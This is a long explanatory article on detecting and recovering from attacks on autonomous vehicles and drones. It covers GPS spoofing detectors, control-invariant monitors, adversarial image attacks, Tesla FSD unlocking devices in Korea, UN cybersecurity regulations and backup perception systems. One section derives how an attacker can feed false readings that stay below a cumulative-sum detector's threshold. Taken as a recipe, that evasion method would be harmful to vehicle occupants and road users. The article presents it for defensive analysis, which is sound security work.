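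But the attack was crude. The rover's reported speed jumped to 80 metres per second, its cross-track error exceeded 740 metres, and it lost contact with all satellites. A rule that flags any speed above 5 metres per second would have caught that spike without machine learning.

The false-positive rate for the campus test, calculated from the published precision and recall, is about 0.6%. At one sample per second, that means about 23 false flags per hour.

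Abrar and colleagues measured detection delay on the single session, in which spoofing began at second 142. The neural network flagged it after 10 seconds, and the other classifiers took 10 or 16. The baseline, the rover's own failsafe, took 23 seconds. It uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a model's predictions with noisy sensor readings, and it triggers when the filter measures too much inconsistency in two sensors for one second.

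The neural network was thus 56.5% faster, but this comparison covers one attack, and the failsafe was not tuned to the same false-alarm rate. The researchers say 10 seconds is considerably high for a self-driving car, but note that the false signal needs 4 to 7 seconds to take effect. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 140 metres in 10 seconds.

The delay also casts doubt on the error rates reported after tuning the threshold, 0.21% false positives and 0.12% misses on the same session. A 10-second delay should by itself produce about ten missed samples per classifier, yet the tuning results show one missed sample for two trained networks together. The scores in the table above imply about 37 misses for the same two networks.

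In the CARLA simulator, the neural network's average F1 score was 97.1%. The simulated attack added random noise as large as the spread of a vehicle's positions over its whole trip. Readings came ten times a second, so the reported position would have jumped back and forth across the map faster than any car could move.

### Detectors for gradual spoofing

A more careful attacker starts with the true position and gradually shifts it. Abrar and colleagues left stealthier attacks to future work, including false routes that match the shape of the road.

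*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) uses clustering to detect false positions. The method groups data points that lie close together and treats isolated points as outliers. In principle, it needs no labelled examples of attacks, but a false position that drifts slowly enough may never become isolated.

Two papers from 2026 deal directly with gradual attacks. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* criticises detectors that use only the size of the residual. (GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation systems such as GPS.) The paper proposes separating the residual's level, its rate of change, and the change in that rate.

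For example, the residuals 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 metres have the same average as 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The first series rises by 0.1 metres at each step, as it would if someone were gradually shifting the reported position, while the second looks like noise. With b = 0.5, the cumulative sum never exceeds 0.1 for either series.

*High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) makes a related criticism of GPS-IDS, grouping it with detectors that classify features instead of modelling how weak evidence builds up. The criticism is fair, since the GPS-IDS classifiers classify each sample separately. But using rates of change amplifies noise, so a detector needs either a good receiver or a long stretch of readings to recognise a slow trend.

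### Control invariants on drones and rovers

The same idea works for commands. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, built a model of how a vehicle responds when its navigation software asks for something, such as a 30-degree turn:

next state = A · state + B · target

predicted output = C · state + D · target

A, B, C and D are tables of numbers that depend on the vehicle's weight, shape and control software. The researchers recorded a vehicle on normal missions and calculated the numbers that best fitted the recordings. For one drone, about five missions were enough. They then inserted the check into the vehicle's control program without needing its source code.

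At each step, the check squares the difference between the predicted and measured output and averages the squares over a time window. If the average exceeds a threshold, the check raises an alarm. If the window ends without an alarm, the check starts again from zero. On a real rover, the window was 4.2 seconds long and the check added 0.53% to the running time.

Choi and colleagues tested eleven combinations of vehicle and control software. Most were drones and two were ground rovers. Some of the vehicles were real and others simulated. These are three of the attacks on real vehicles:

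| Vehicle | Attack | Effect | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | Altered steering signal | Drove in circles | 0.1 s |
| Rover | False GPS position | Left its route and ended in the wrong place | 0.6 s |
| Drone | Control setting changed sixfold | Flew in a circle and lost balance | 1.1 s |

The changed setting took longest to detect because it affects the motion only gradually. Across the wider tests, the method caught every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average, and raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions per vehicle. With so few missions, the true false-alarm rate for a single vehicle could still be as high as one mission in seven.

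The researchers assumed that the attacker can't change the control program, which contains the detector. Someone who can edit that program can disable the detector, as with a hash check. The method therefore suits detecting attacks that reach the vehicle from outside or change a signal after it leaves the controller.

### SAVIOR's car and drone

Quinonez and colleagues replaced the linear equations with more accurate nonlinear ones, such as the bicycle model above, and replaced the time window with the cumulative sum. They tested the result on an Intel Aero drone and on a small self-driving car built on the chassis of a Traxxas rally car.

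In one test of SAVIOR, a car used a camera to follow a line on the floor. A malicious program replaced the camera image with one that shifted the line by half a metre, and the car steered away from the real line. SAVIOR detected the attack in 0.1 seconds. In a drone test, it detected false GPS positions in 0.2 seconds. The check used about 2% of the processor's time on the car and 5% on the drone.

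The detector caught the camera attack by comparing the measured distance to the line with the distance that the car's speed and steering implied. It didn't examine the false image, which was a normal picture. The false line was detectable because a car can't move half a metre sideways between two frames. One that drifted slowly would be much harder to catch.

The researchers also ran their own version of Choi's method on the drone, with a three-second window. SAVIOR caught nearly all attacks with a false-positive rate below 2%. When the threshold for Choi's method was low enough to catch nearly all attacks, its false-positive rate was about 40%. This is consistent with the method's clean record in the 2018 tests, which used higher thresholds and attacks with large effects.

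They give two reasons for the difference. The linear model makes larger errors in normal flight, so it needs a higher threshold. Also, a window that resets to zero discards earlier evidence, so evidence of a weak attack may never build up enough to trigger an alarm.

SAVIOR also raises false alarms when conditions differ from its model. In simulation, a sudden wind moved the drone in ways the equations didn't include, and the score crossed the threshold. Adding a wind sensor fixed this. Ice, a heavy trailer or a flat tyre would cause similar trouble for a car, and not all of these are easy to measure with a sensor.

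### Five attack classes on the Yahboom

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) studied what else changes when someone attacks a small car. They used two research vehicles, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, but all the published measurements of attack effects come from the Yahboom, which has the faster computer. A neural network takes the camera image and outputs the point on the road to aim for, and a controller converts that point into steering.

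The study covers five classes of attack:

- FGSM changes the image's pixels in one calculated step to mislead the network.
- PGD does the same in many small steps, here ten.
- A man-in-the-middle attack alters data on its way through the software, either the image going into the network or the steering output coming out.
- A denial-of-service attack delays or drops camera frames.
- A phantom attack projects false lane lines onto the road.

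Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack, with ten runs per attack. The researchers measured how far the steering moved from its normal average, and how the computing time per frame and the frame rate changed:

| Attack | Steering shift | Computing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – | – |
| Altered steering output | 0.72 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
| Synthetic camera image | 0.34 | +9.0% | −0.8% |
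| FGSM | 0.27 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| PGD | 0.42 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| Dropped frames | 0.08 | +25.3% | −74.8% |
| Projected lane lines | 0.27 | −6.5% | +4.0% |

Altering the steering output produced the largest shift but barely changed computing time or frame rate, presumably because replacing one number takes little computation. A monitor that tracks only the computer's workload would miss this alteration.

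The average shift of 0.72 is uncertain because the shift varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The study marks the steering shift as statistically significant for every attack except this one.

Nguyen and colleagues call these patterns fingerprints and suggest that a detector could use them to identify the type of attack. They did not build or test such a detector, and its false alarm rate is not yet known. They also propose defences, but state that they deployed none in their experiments.

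Some of the signatures may also be specific to the experiment. PGD slowed the car so much because the researchers computed the attack on the car's own processor. An attacker who prepared the changes on another computer could mislead the network without adding that load. The steering shift is measured from average steering, so a sharp bend could look like an attack.

A residual would account for the bend, because it compares the steering with what the car should be doing at that moment. To catch the altered output, the detector could compare the network's output with the command that reaches the motor controller, or with the measured turn. Nguyen and colleagues propose a check of the first kind. It would work only if the attacker can't also change the detector's copy of the network's output.

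### Staying below the threshold

An attacker who knows the model can choose false readings that never set off the alarm. Quinonez and colleagues worked out the most damaging choice against the cumulative sum:

false reading = predicted reading ± (τ + b − S)

If b = 0.5 metres and τ = 2 metres, as before, and the score S starts at zero, the first false reading can be 2.5 metres from the prediction. This brings S to exactly 2, which doesn't exceed the threshold. The attacker can then add 0.5 metres at every reading, because the allowance b cancels it and S stays at 2 throughout the attack.

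The same rule limits the attacker. S rises by at least |r| − b at every reading, so if it starts at zero and never exceeds τ, the residuals over n readings must satisfy:

|r(1)| + |r(2)| + … + |r(n)| ≤ τ + n · b

Over ten readings, the total is at most 2 + 10 × 0.5 = 7 metres. The threshold τ limits how far the attacker can go at once, and b limits how fast they can continue.

Position errors add up if the model starts each prediction from the last reported position, which may already be false. After ten seconds, the reported position can be 7 metres from the true one. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so if it relied on GPS alone to stay in its lane, the first false reading would be enough to steer it out. Thresholds that tolerate ordinary GPS noise are too loose to protect lane keeping, so a car needs its cameras or LiDAR for that.

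The model can also start from a trusted position and calculate every later one from the wheel speeds and gyroscope. The residual then contains the whole displacement, and an attacker can sustain an error of only 0.5 metres. But the calculated position drifts even without an attack, so the designer has to raise b as the trip goes on or correct the position with GPS, which lets the attacker influence it again.

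Choi's time window lets an attacker maintain a larger error than the cumulative sum does. It compares the average squared error with the threshold, so an attacker can maintain an error equal to the threshold's square root. One of the drones had a threshold of 91 for its roll angle, in degrees, so an attacker could falsify that angle by about 9.5 degrees indefinitely. With the cumulative sum, the lasting error depends on b, which only has to exceed the average normal error, whereas Choi's threshold has to exceed the highest average squared error of any window in normal flight.

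Quinonez and colleagues falsified a drone's altitude for 20 seconds while staying below each detector's threshold. The drone crashed with the older detector, but with SAVIOR it drifted slightly and returned to its altitude afterwards. They suggest judging detectors by the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause, plotted against the expected time between false alarms. This is a better measure than the share of attacks detected, which is zero by definition for this attacker.

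Such an attack requires knowing the model, the current score and the vehicle's next command, and producing precise false readings from outside. Choi and colleagues consider this difficult in practice, mainly because the attacker rarely knows the planned route and commands. That difficulty is a reasonable defence against someone with a radio transmitter by the road, but a poor one against malicious software on the driving computer, which can read all of these values directly. The August 2026 paper on gradual spoofing cites studies in which carefully designed false signals fitted the vehicle's motion well enough to mislead multi-sensor systems too.

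Keeping the sign of the residual can tighten the limit. Normal errors fall on both sides of the prediction and largely cancel, while an attacker who wants to move the car left has to keep pushing left. If normal errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, their average size is 0.4 metres, so the allowance b has to be larger than that. Their average with the sign included is zero, so a signed test could use an allowance of 0.1 metres, which would cut the lasting drift from 0.5 metres per reading to 0.1. The smaller allowance requires a higher τ to avoid false alarms, which gives the attacker a larger initial jump. A car could run both tests, one for jumps and one for slow drift.

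## Devices that unlock Tesla's driving software

The attackers in the laboratory tests altered messages and commands to make a vehicle drive wrongly. In 2026, Tesla owners in several countries tampered with their own cars by connecting small devices to the CAN bus. The devices switched on Full Self-Driving (FSD) where regulators had not approved it. FSD is Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance software. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must supervise it at all times.

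Tampering by a car's owner is hard to detect. Owners can work on the car undisturbed for as long as they like, and they have good reason to hide the evidence. They also want the software to drive well, so there may be no odd driving to detect.

### From a ministry warning to 80 suspects

The use of these devices is best documented in South Korea. In spring 2026, FSD was legal there only in the US-built Model S, Model X and Cybertruck, which a trade agreement exempts from Korean safety certification. The China-built Model 3 and Model Y had no exemption, although they share hardware with the US-built cars. Kim Pil-su, a professor of automotive engineering quoted by The Investor, thinks some owners used the devices to avoid the price difference. US-built Teslas cost about 20 million won ($13,600) more, and FSD costs another 8 to 9 million won.

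On 31 March, the land ministry warned owners that unlocking FSD was illegal. Tesla Korea had found a vulnerability in its vehicle software and reported it as a cybersecurity threat, according to DigitalToday.

By early April, Tesla was remotely disabling FSD in cars with these devices. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* reports that owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey lost the function after Tesla woke their cars over the network and found a device.

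On 23 April, the ministry said it had asked the police to investigate. The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request* reports that attempts had fallen sharply that month but had not stopped. Park Yong-gap, a member of parliament, later released a count of 85 recorded attempts up to 28 April.

On 27 October, Seoul police announced that they had referred 80 owners to prosecutors and seized 21 devices. Some owners had bought their devices from Europe or China, and others had built their own, according to IT之家's *80名特斯拉韩国车主因非法破解激活FSD而被移送检方，查扣21台设备* (2026), a Chinese report based on Korean news agencies. The owners face up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won.

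Korean reports don't support the claim, made by several English-language outlets, that police arrested the 80 suspects. Kenney (2026) makes this claim in *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode*. 서울신문's *테슬라 'FSD' 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026) uses *songchi*, which means sending a case to prosecutors. 이데일리's *테슬라 'FSD', 인증 없이 켰다…80명 무더기 '적발'* (2026) adds *geomgeo*, a police term for catching a suspect, with or without taking the person into custody, and this may be where "arrested" came from. Schock (2026), summarizing the coverage in German in *Schwarzfahrer 🚗 Tesla-Fahrer knacken Full-Self-Driving-Sperre*, says explicitly that police referred the suspects without arresting them.

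The scale of use outside Korea is much less certain. Loynds (2026), in *South Korea Is Cracking Down On Tesla Users Using This Dangerous Mod*, mentions an estimate of 100,000 owners in China but gives no source, so the figure is not usable.

### Genuine software in the wrong car

The devices reportedly falsify messages. Carscoops writes that they make the car treat its location as one where FSD may run. Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers* describes a connection to the CAN bus that bypasses a regional lock. But the Seoul police have not explained how the seized devices work, and Schock notes that observers inferred the CAN connection from a police photo.

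If the press accounts are right, the driving software can be the same code and model weights that Tesla released. Their digests would then match the baseline however often the car checked them, whether it hashed the stored copy or the one in memory.

The ministry nevertheless counts unlocking as an illegal change to software. This is reasonable, because the car now runs a function that nobody has certified for it. But it means that a hash check on the driving software cannot detect everything the law counts as an "unauthorised change".

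Hashing the car's settings would detect the device only if it left a lasting change in a file. Even then, the maker would need a separate baseline for each car, since region and purchased options vary and sometimes change legitimately.

A physical model can detect little either, because the car follows its software's commands, unlike in the tests with altered steering commands.

Authenticated messages would address the cause more directly, as long as the secret key stayed inside the car's control units. But adding authentication to the CAN bus of cars already on the road may require new hardware.

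### Detection from fleet logs

According to Electrek, Tesla monitors vehicle logs for abnormal behaviour. This fleet-wide anomaly detection has two advantages over a detector in a single car. Once Tesla recognises the traces of one device, it can search for them in every other car's logs. It can also search old logs for tampering that nobody noticed at the time.

The press accounts don't make clear where the detection happens. Electrek describes Tesla waking cars and scanning them remotely. Carscoops quotes an on-screen message that begins "Your vehicle has detected", which suggests an onboard check. The Investor reports that Tesla Korea also issued software updates to block unauthorised access. Tesla may well have used all three methods.

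The location affects the detection delay. For a detector on a remote server:

delay = wait for the next upload + time for analysis + time for the command to reach the car

None of the accounts gives a delay. As a hypothetical example, if a car uploaded its logs once a day and the analysis took an hour, the delay would average about 13 hours and could reach 25, even if the command arrived instantly. That may be tolerable when the software drives as designed. A check that slow would be useless against a swapped stop-sign label, but an on-board check could react in seconds.

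The accounts also don't specify which signs in the logs count as abnormal. One obvious test, which needs no model of normal driving, is to check the logs for FSD running in cars that Tesla's records don't list as allowed to use it. This test would rarely flag anyone wrongly if the records were correct and the logs complete.

Neither condition is safe to assume. IT之家 reports that police found some of the Korean suspects had exchanged advice online about keeping their use of FSD out of the vehicle's records. If a car's logs contain no trace of this use, the server cannot distinguish it from a car that has never had a device.

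If log entries were numbered and authenticated, similar to the measurements in ERASMUS, deletions would leave detectable gaps, provided the owner cannot tamper with the logging component. But a gap is weaker evidence of tampering in a car than in a fixed device, because a car in an underground garage may be offline for days.

Hidden logs also make April's fall in attempts hard to interpret. Some owners probably gave up when Tesla began to switch FSD off, but others may have learned to avoid being recorded. The 85 attempts include only those detected, and the share missed is unknown.

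### False flags among 176,000 cars

None of the press accounts gives a false-alarm rate for Tesla's detector. The Korean figures show how low it would have to be.

By The Investor's count, 180,684 Teslas were registered in the country in spring and only 4,292 could legally use FSD, which leaves 176,392 that could not. Suppose that the 85 recorded attempts came from 85 different cars and that the detector caught every one. The table shows what would happen at various false-positive rates, here the share of innocent cars that the detector flags over the whole period:

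| False-positive rate per car | Owners flagged wrongly | Share of flagged owners who had tampered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,764 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 176 | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 83% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 98% |

A detector that correctly clears 99.9% of untampered cars would still wrongly flag two owners for every guilty one it caught. The problem gets worse if the detector checks every car daily. A daily false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about 53 wrong flags a month, if the errors were independent from day to day.

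The message on the screen refers to "an unauthorized third-party device", a much wider category than devices that unlock FSD. A diagnostic reader, an accessory fitted by a workshop, or a repair with a used computer from another market might leave traces on the bus similar to those of an unlocking device and trigger a false flag.

The list of cars allowed to use FSD could also be wrong or out of date, and the published counts give little reason to trust it. Lee (2026), in *Tesla Korea's 'unverified' FSD under scrutiny*, reports about 45,000 US-built cars with FSD on Korean roads in October, ten times the spring figure. Kalmowitz (2026), in *Tesla Allegedly Misled Thousands Of South Korean Customers About 'Full Self-Driving'*, likewise puts the share of registered Teslas that can legally use FSD at 20%, up from 2.4%.

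New sales are too few to explain the difference. Tesla registered 89,148 cars in Korea from January to September, and Lee writes that China-built models make up more than 70% of its sales, so at most about 27,000 of the new cars could be US-built. The spring count covers only the Model S, Model X and Cybertruck, so the later count may include other US-built models. Tesla presumably has better records than the newspapers, but a detector that relied on the spring list would have flagged tens of thousands of legal users.

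### FSD goes, basic Autopilot stays

After detecting a device, Tesla withdrew FSD and left the car with basic Autopilot, a simpler driver-assistance system. The owner could still drive the car. According to the message Carscoops quotes, "some driver assistance functions have been disabled for safety reasons".

Withdrawing FSD is a mild but suitable fallback. FSD already requires an attentive driver, so no second computer has to take over. The timing matters more, because withdrawing FSD in the middle of a bend would force a sudden handover, with the problems that rules on stopping manoeuvres try to address. Electrek describes Tesla waking the cars, which suggests that they were parked, avoiding those problems.

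Switching off a function is a weaker protection against an attacker, because the device stays plugged in and may still be able to send messages on the bus. Tesla told owners that the devices were a cybersecurity threat because others could exploit the weaknesses they create. If so, basic Autopilot is also at risk, since it too steers and brakes. Removing the device and inspecting the car would address that risk, but Tesla can't do either remotely.

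The response also went beyond what safety requires. Electrek reported in April that owners in China had received notice of a permanent ban, even if they had paid for FSD. On the small QCar, by contrast, the primary perception module resumed as soon as its files matched the baseline again. A ban that continues after the owner has removed the device is a penalty that may deter others but no longer protects anyone from that device.

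It is unclear how dangerous the unlocked cars were. Seoul police warned that FSD might misread the road or act against the driver's intention in these cars. Schock reports no known accidents. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Tesla Korea's country manager said the company had not asked the Korean authorities to test FSD in any car, including those that use it legally. Whether a car could use FSD legally therefore depended on the certification rules, and nobody had compared how the two groups of cars drive in Korea. A detector that enforces these rules finds unauthorised use, which is not necessarily dangerous.

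### An owner who did nothing

In Korea, what a wrongly flagged owner loses depends on where the car was built. The owner of a US-built car loses a working function that costs 8 to 9 million won. The owner of a China-built car can't legally use FSD, even after paying for it. Some of these owners sued for refunds. At a hearing in March, Tesla answered that it had never promised a date and owed no refund, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Government Regulation Is the Issue"...Tesla Denies Responsibility*. A ban would still matter to owners of China-built cars, because it could outlast the legal restriction. Dutch regulators approved FSD in April, when Tesla was disabling it in European cars.

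The other consequences could be more serious. Electrek reports that Tesla told owners by email that they would be fully liable for any accident while using a device. Tesla also reserved the right to refuse warranty repairs, whether or not the device had caused the damage. An owner whose car was falsely flagged could have to dispute the flag to get a failed motor repaired under warranty.

In Korea, a flag might also lead to a criminal investigation. Police seized 21 devices from 80 suspects. Unless suspects shared devices, at least 59 cases must rely on other evidence, such as confessions, purchase records, online posts or vehicle logs. It is unclear from the published accounts how much of the evidence came from Tesla's logs, but the quality of those logs could matter more when police have fewer devices.

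Electrek objects that Tesla can wake a car, scan its software and revoke a paid function without the owner's consent, and that the owner finds out only afterwards. But it considers the action against these devices justified. Tesla writes the detector, holds the logs, decides what they prove and carries out the penalty. Outsiders struggle to check any of this, partly because Korean privacy law restricts the authorities' access to data from individual cars, as The Investor notes.

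This problem is worse with log analysis than with a hash check. Anyone with a file and its trusted digest can repeat a hash check and get the same answer, but repeating a judgement about "abnormal behaviour" requires the logs, the detector and its threshold.

There is a good argument for letting the maker act first with a quick, reversible suspension, because only the maker sees the whole fleet and waiting for a court would leave uncertified software driving on public roads for months. This argument doesn't extend to a permanent ban or a refused warranty claim, since neither is urgent. A detector accurate enough to justify a temporary suspension may not be accurate enough to justify a permanent penalty, so before imposing one the maker could give the owner the relevant log entries and let an independent examiner inspect the car.

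### UN Regulations 155 and 156, and Korea's rules

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers seeking approval under it to do this general kind of monitoring. They must have a Cyber Security Management System, a set of documented processes for handling cyber risks over a vehicle's lifetime, including monitoring for attacks, detecting them and responding to them. The monitoring must be continual, include cars already on the road, and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. It must also respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, particularly over consent, which is relevant to Electrek's complaint.

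The vehicles themselves need measures to detect and prevent attacks and to provide data for investigating them later. For malicious internal messages, however, the annex only recommends considering detection.

The regulation sets no maximum detection delay, miss rate or false-alarm rate. When a threat needs a response, manufacturers must deal with it within "a reasonable timeframe", and they must report on their monitoring to the approval authority at least once a year. The authority could approve a detector that takes a second or one that takes a week, if it accepts the manufacturer's reasoning.

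UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of software updates, and to protect the software version numbers stored in the car from unauthorised changes. They must also keep records that identify each approved software version, including data for validating its integrity, such as a digest. But the regulation doesn't require the car to hash its software again while driving. It also offers little protection against a device that leaves the software unchanged and falsifies messages.

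The ministry cited two Korean provisions, which DigitalToday summarises. Article 29 of the Motor Vehicle Management Act bans anyone from driving a car that fails the safety standards, and the ministry says a China-built Tesla with unlocked FSD fails them. Article 35 prohibits changing, installing, adding or deleting software without authorisation if this could affect safe driving. Both provisions are aimed at the modified car and whoever modified it, and neither sets a standard for how quickly or accurately a manufacturer must detect the change.

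The manufacturer's part falls under a Cybersecurity Management System, the kind that Regulation 155 requires. The Asia Business Daily describes Tesla's remote deactivation as a measure under this system. Park argues that investigations and remote blocking come too late and that Korea needs new legislation. A useful addition would be to require manufacturers to report how many cars they flag, how many of those flags are wrong, and how long the tampering lasted before they detected it.

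## A backup perception system takes over

Tesla could withdraw FSD because each car had a driver. A driverless car still has to detect what is on the road after an alarm. The QCar's backup module does the same job as the module it replaces. Other designs fall back on something much simpler, or replace a distrusted sensor's readings with estimates.

### A simple component in reserve

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea of a simpler backup in 2001, under the name simplex architecture. A capable but unverified component normally runs the system while a monitor checks for danger. The monitor hands control to a simpler, verified component before the system reaches a state from which that component could no longer keep it safe. The backup can be slow and clumsy, as long as engineers can prove what it will do. The switch doesn't depend on why the capable component failed, so it can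 respond to a programming error or to tampering.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which Sha co-authored, applies this to obstacle detection. The capable component is Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, and the verified one is Depth Clustering, a LiDAR algorithm without a neural network. Both run all the time. If Depth Clustering finds an obstacle that Apollo has missed, and the car could hit it within its stopping time, the safety software brakes.

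### What the verified detector guarantees

A LiDAR has a vertical stack of lasers that point at different angles. On flat ground, neighbouring lasers hit points at the same height. Depth Clustering computes the slope of the line between two such points:

α = arctan(difference in height / difference in distance)

If α changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm treats the new point as part of an obstacle. Suppose one laser hits the road 19 metres away, and the next hits an object 20 metres away at a height of 0.3 metres. The slope is arctan(0.3 / 1), or 17°, so the algorithm reports an obstacle. Farther out, the lasers hit the road at wider intervals. If one hits the road at 32 metres and the next hits an object at 40 metres, again 0.3 metres up, the slope is only 2°. The algorithm then wrongly classifies the object as road unless another laser hits it higher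 up.

Because the rule is so simple, Bansal and colleagues could prove how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to find it at a given distance. From this they derived the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking deceleration, L the computing delay and D the distance available for stopping. For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, such as the back of a saloon car, they calculate a limit of 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h), assuming a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds. These figures imply a stopping distance of about 21 metres, far less than the LiDAR's 100-metre range.

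The assumed delay is optimistic. In the paper's measurements, the safety software took up to 0.048 seconds, not counting the wait for sensor data. If the LiDAR completes a scan every 0.1 seconds, the worst delay is about 0.148 seconds, and the guarantee still holds up to a slightly lower speed limit of 16.7 metres per second (60 km/h).

The tests support it. In 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, 7,565 obstacles posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison confirmed that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of them, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, and concluded that it had missed no obstacles. They also simulated cases in which Apollo failed to report a vehicle in the car's path. Below the speed limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the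 start.

But the guarantee has large gaps. It covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it excludes a car that pulls out across the road. It also assumes that every laser pulse returns from the first solid object it hits, but very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can prevent this. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the LiDAR's range tenfold. A range of 10 metres would lower the speed limit to about 12 metres per second. Dense fog cuts the range to 1 metre, which is too short to reach the patch of road the algorithm needs as its starting point.

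Bansal and colleagues also exclude false LiDAR signals, so their proof covers accidental faults but not an attacker who targets the LiDAR.

The algorithm also doesn't identify objects. A car can avoid a truck without classifying it as a truck, and leaving out classification makes the detector easier to verify. But it also means the safety software can't recognize road signs. If an attacker swapped the stop-sign label, the software would find no missed obstacle at an empty junction and would let the car drive across.

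### Two paths in the Connected Dependability Cage

Perception Simplex can only brake. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) propose a design that lets the car keep driving on its simpler perception path.

The main path contains several neural networks that use different sensors. Each network produces a list of objects with their classes, positions and orientations. A voter drops any list that differs too much from the others, and the software fuses the rest. The backup path groups neighbouring LiDAR points into clusters and fits shapes to them within fixed size limits. It treats rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians.

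Two monitors trigger the changes:

- The function monitor compares the object lists within a "Safe Zone" around the car, whose size depends on speed, steering angle, braking distance and the car's dimensions. If the lists differ by more than the limits from a hazard analysis, the voter excludes the inconsistent network.
- The anomaly monitor looks for camera images unlike the training data. When it finds one, a switch moves the car to the rule-based path, because all the networks may be unreliable in an unfamiliar scene.

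If the car can't resolve the problem itself, it can stop, and an operator in a remote control centre can take over.

The researchers tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. In one test, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the picture as a truck, while the LiDAR network did not classify the box. Once the box was inside the Safe Zone, the function monitor raised a flag and the car made an emergency stop. The car could not use a majority vote to determine which network was wrong, because that requires at least three networks and it had only two.

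In the other test, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car made an emergency stop. The researchers then retrained the perception network on the recording. On the next run, the network recognised the person and the monitor raised no flag. Since the retraining used the same scene, this is weak evidence of how the system would handle other postures and places.

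Neither test involved an attacker. Aslam and colleagues staged a disagreement and an unfamiliar scene, tested each monitor separately, and reported no error rates or delays. They describe the evaluation as qualitative and state that the automatic switch to the rule-based path was "not yet validated", so it is still unknown whether the car can drive on that path. The rule-based path could have difficulty detecting the person on the ground, because a body lying down may not fit the size limits for a pedestrian.

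Tampering could also get past both monitors. After a label swap, the camera image is normal, so the anomaly monitor has nothing to flag. A LiDAR network that can't read signs can't be used to check the camera network's sign labels. A second camera network with its own label table could reveal the swap, but only if the sign were inside the Safe Zone.

### Replacing a sensor with an estimate

If the attack affects only some sensors, the vehicle may not need a second perception path. It can disconnect those sensors and calculate what they should be reporting. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, do this with a system called DeLorean. It continually stores the vehicle's recent states, such as position, speed and orientation. After an alarm, it works as follows:

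1. It identifies the suspect sensors by looking for quantities that changed more between time steps than they do in normal missions.
2. It disconnects those sensors.
3. It starts from stored states that it considers free of attack, and uses the motion model and the control commands to calculate the missing quantities up to the present.
4. It combines these estimates with real readings from the other sensors.

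The researchers compared DeLorean with an earlier method that distrusts every sensor after an alarm. In simulated missions with drones and ground rovers, the success rates were:

| Types of sensor attacked | DeLorean | All sensors replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 100% | 84% |
| 3 | 100% | 84% |
| 4 | 88% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% |

Keeping the intact sensors connected can help a drone stay on course during an attack. In one flight, an attack on a real drone's GPS and accelerometer began during take-off. The earlier method disconnected all the sensors, wrongly estimated that the drone was still below its target height of 10 metres, and sent it up to 18 metres. In a similar mission, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its planned path.

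In tests on three real drones and a rover, DeLorean succeeded in every mission with up to three types of sensor under attack, and in 80% of missions with all five under attack. None of the vehicles crashed. But Dash and colleagues added the false readings in software, kept the vehicle's path free of obstacles, and counted a mission as successful if it ended within 10 metres of the destination, which is nearly the width of three road lanes.

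Besides preventing a crash, a backup system should keep the vehicle within the limits set for its task. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) describe a drone that recovered from a gyroscope attack but then flew at 15 metres, although its mission required at least 25. They trained a recovery controller to stay within such limits and report a 92% success rate. A car would need similar limits for its lane and speed.

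The method can replace a GPS reading by calculating the car's position from its earlier position and motion, but it can't replace a camera this way because no model of the car's motion can predict that a pedestrian will step off the kerb.

### How dead reckoning drifts

Calculating a position from an earlier one, using speed and heading, is known as dead reckoning. For a car travelling fairly straight at speed v, the sideways error after t seconds is roughly:

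e(t) = e₀ + v θ₀ t + ½ v ω t²

Here e₀ is the error in the starting position, θ₀ is the error in the starting heading, and ω is the gyroscope's constant bias. An error in the starting heading makes the position error grow at a steady rate. A gyroscope bias makes the heading error grow over time, so the position error grows with the square of time.

*Wheel-GINS*, a navigation study that cuts off satellite positions for up to two minutes, lists a bias of 200 degrees per hour for a cheap motion sensor. At 10 metres per second, the formula gives these errors:

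| Time without GPS | Starting heading wrong by 1° | Gyroscope bias of 200° per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.9 m | 0.1 m |
| 10 s | 1.7 m | 0.5 m |
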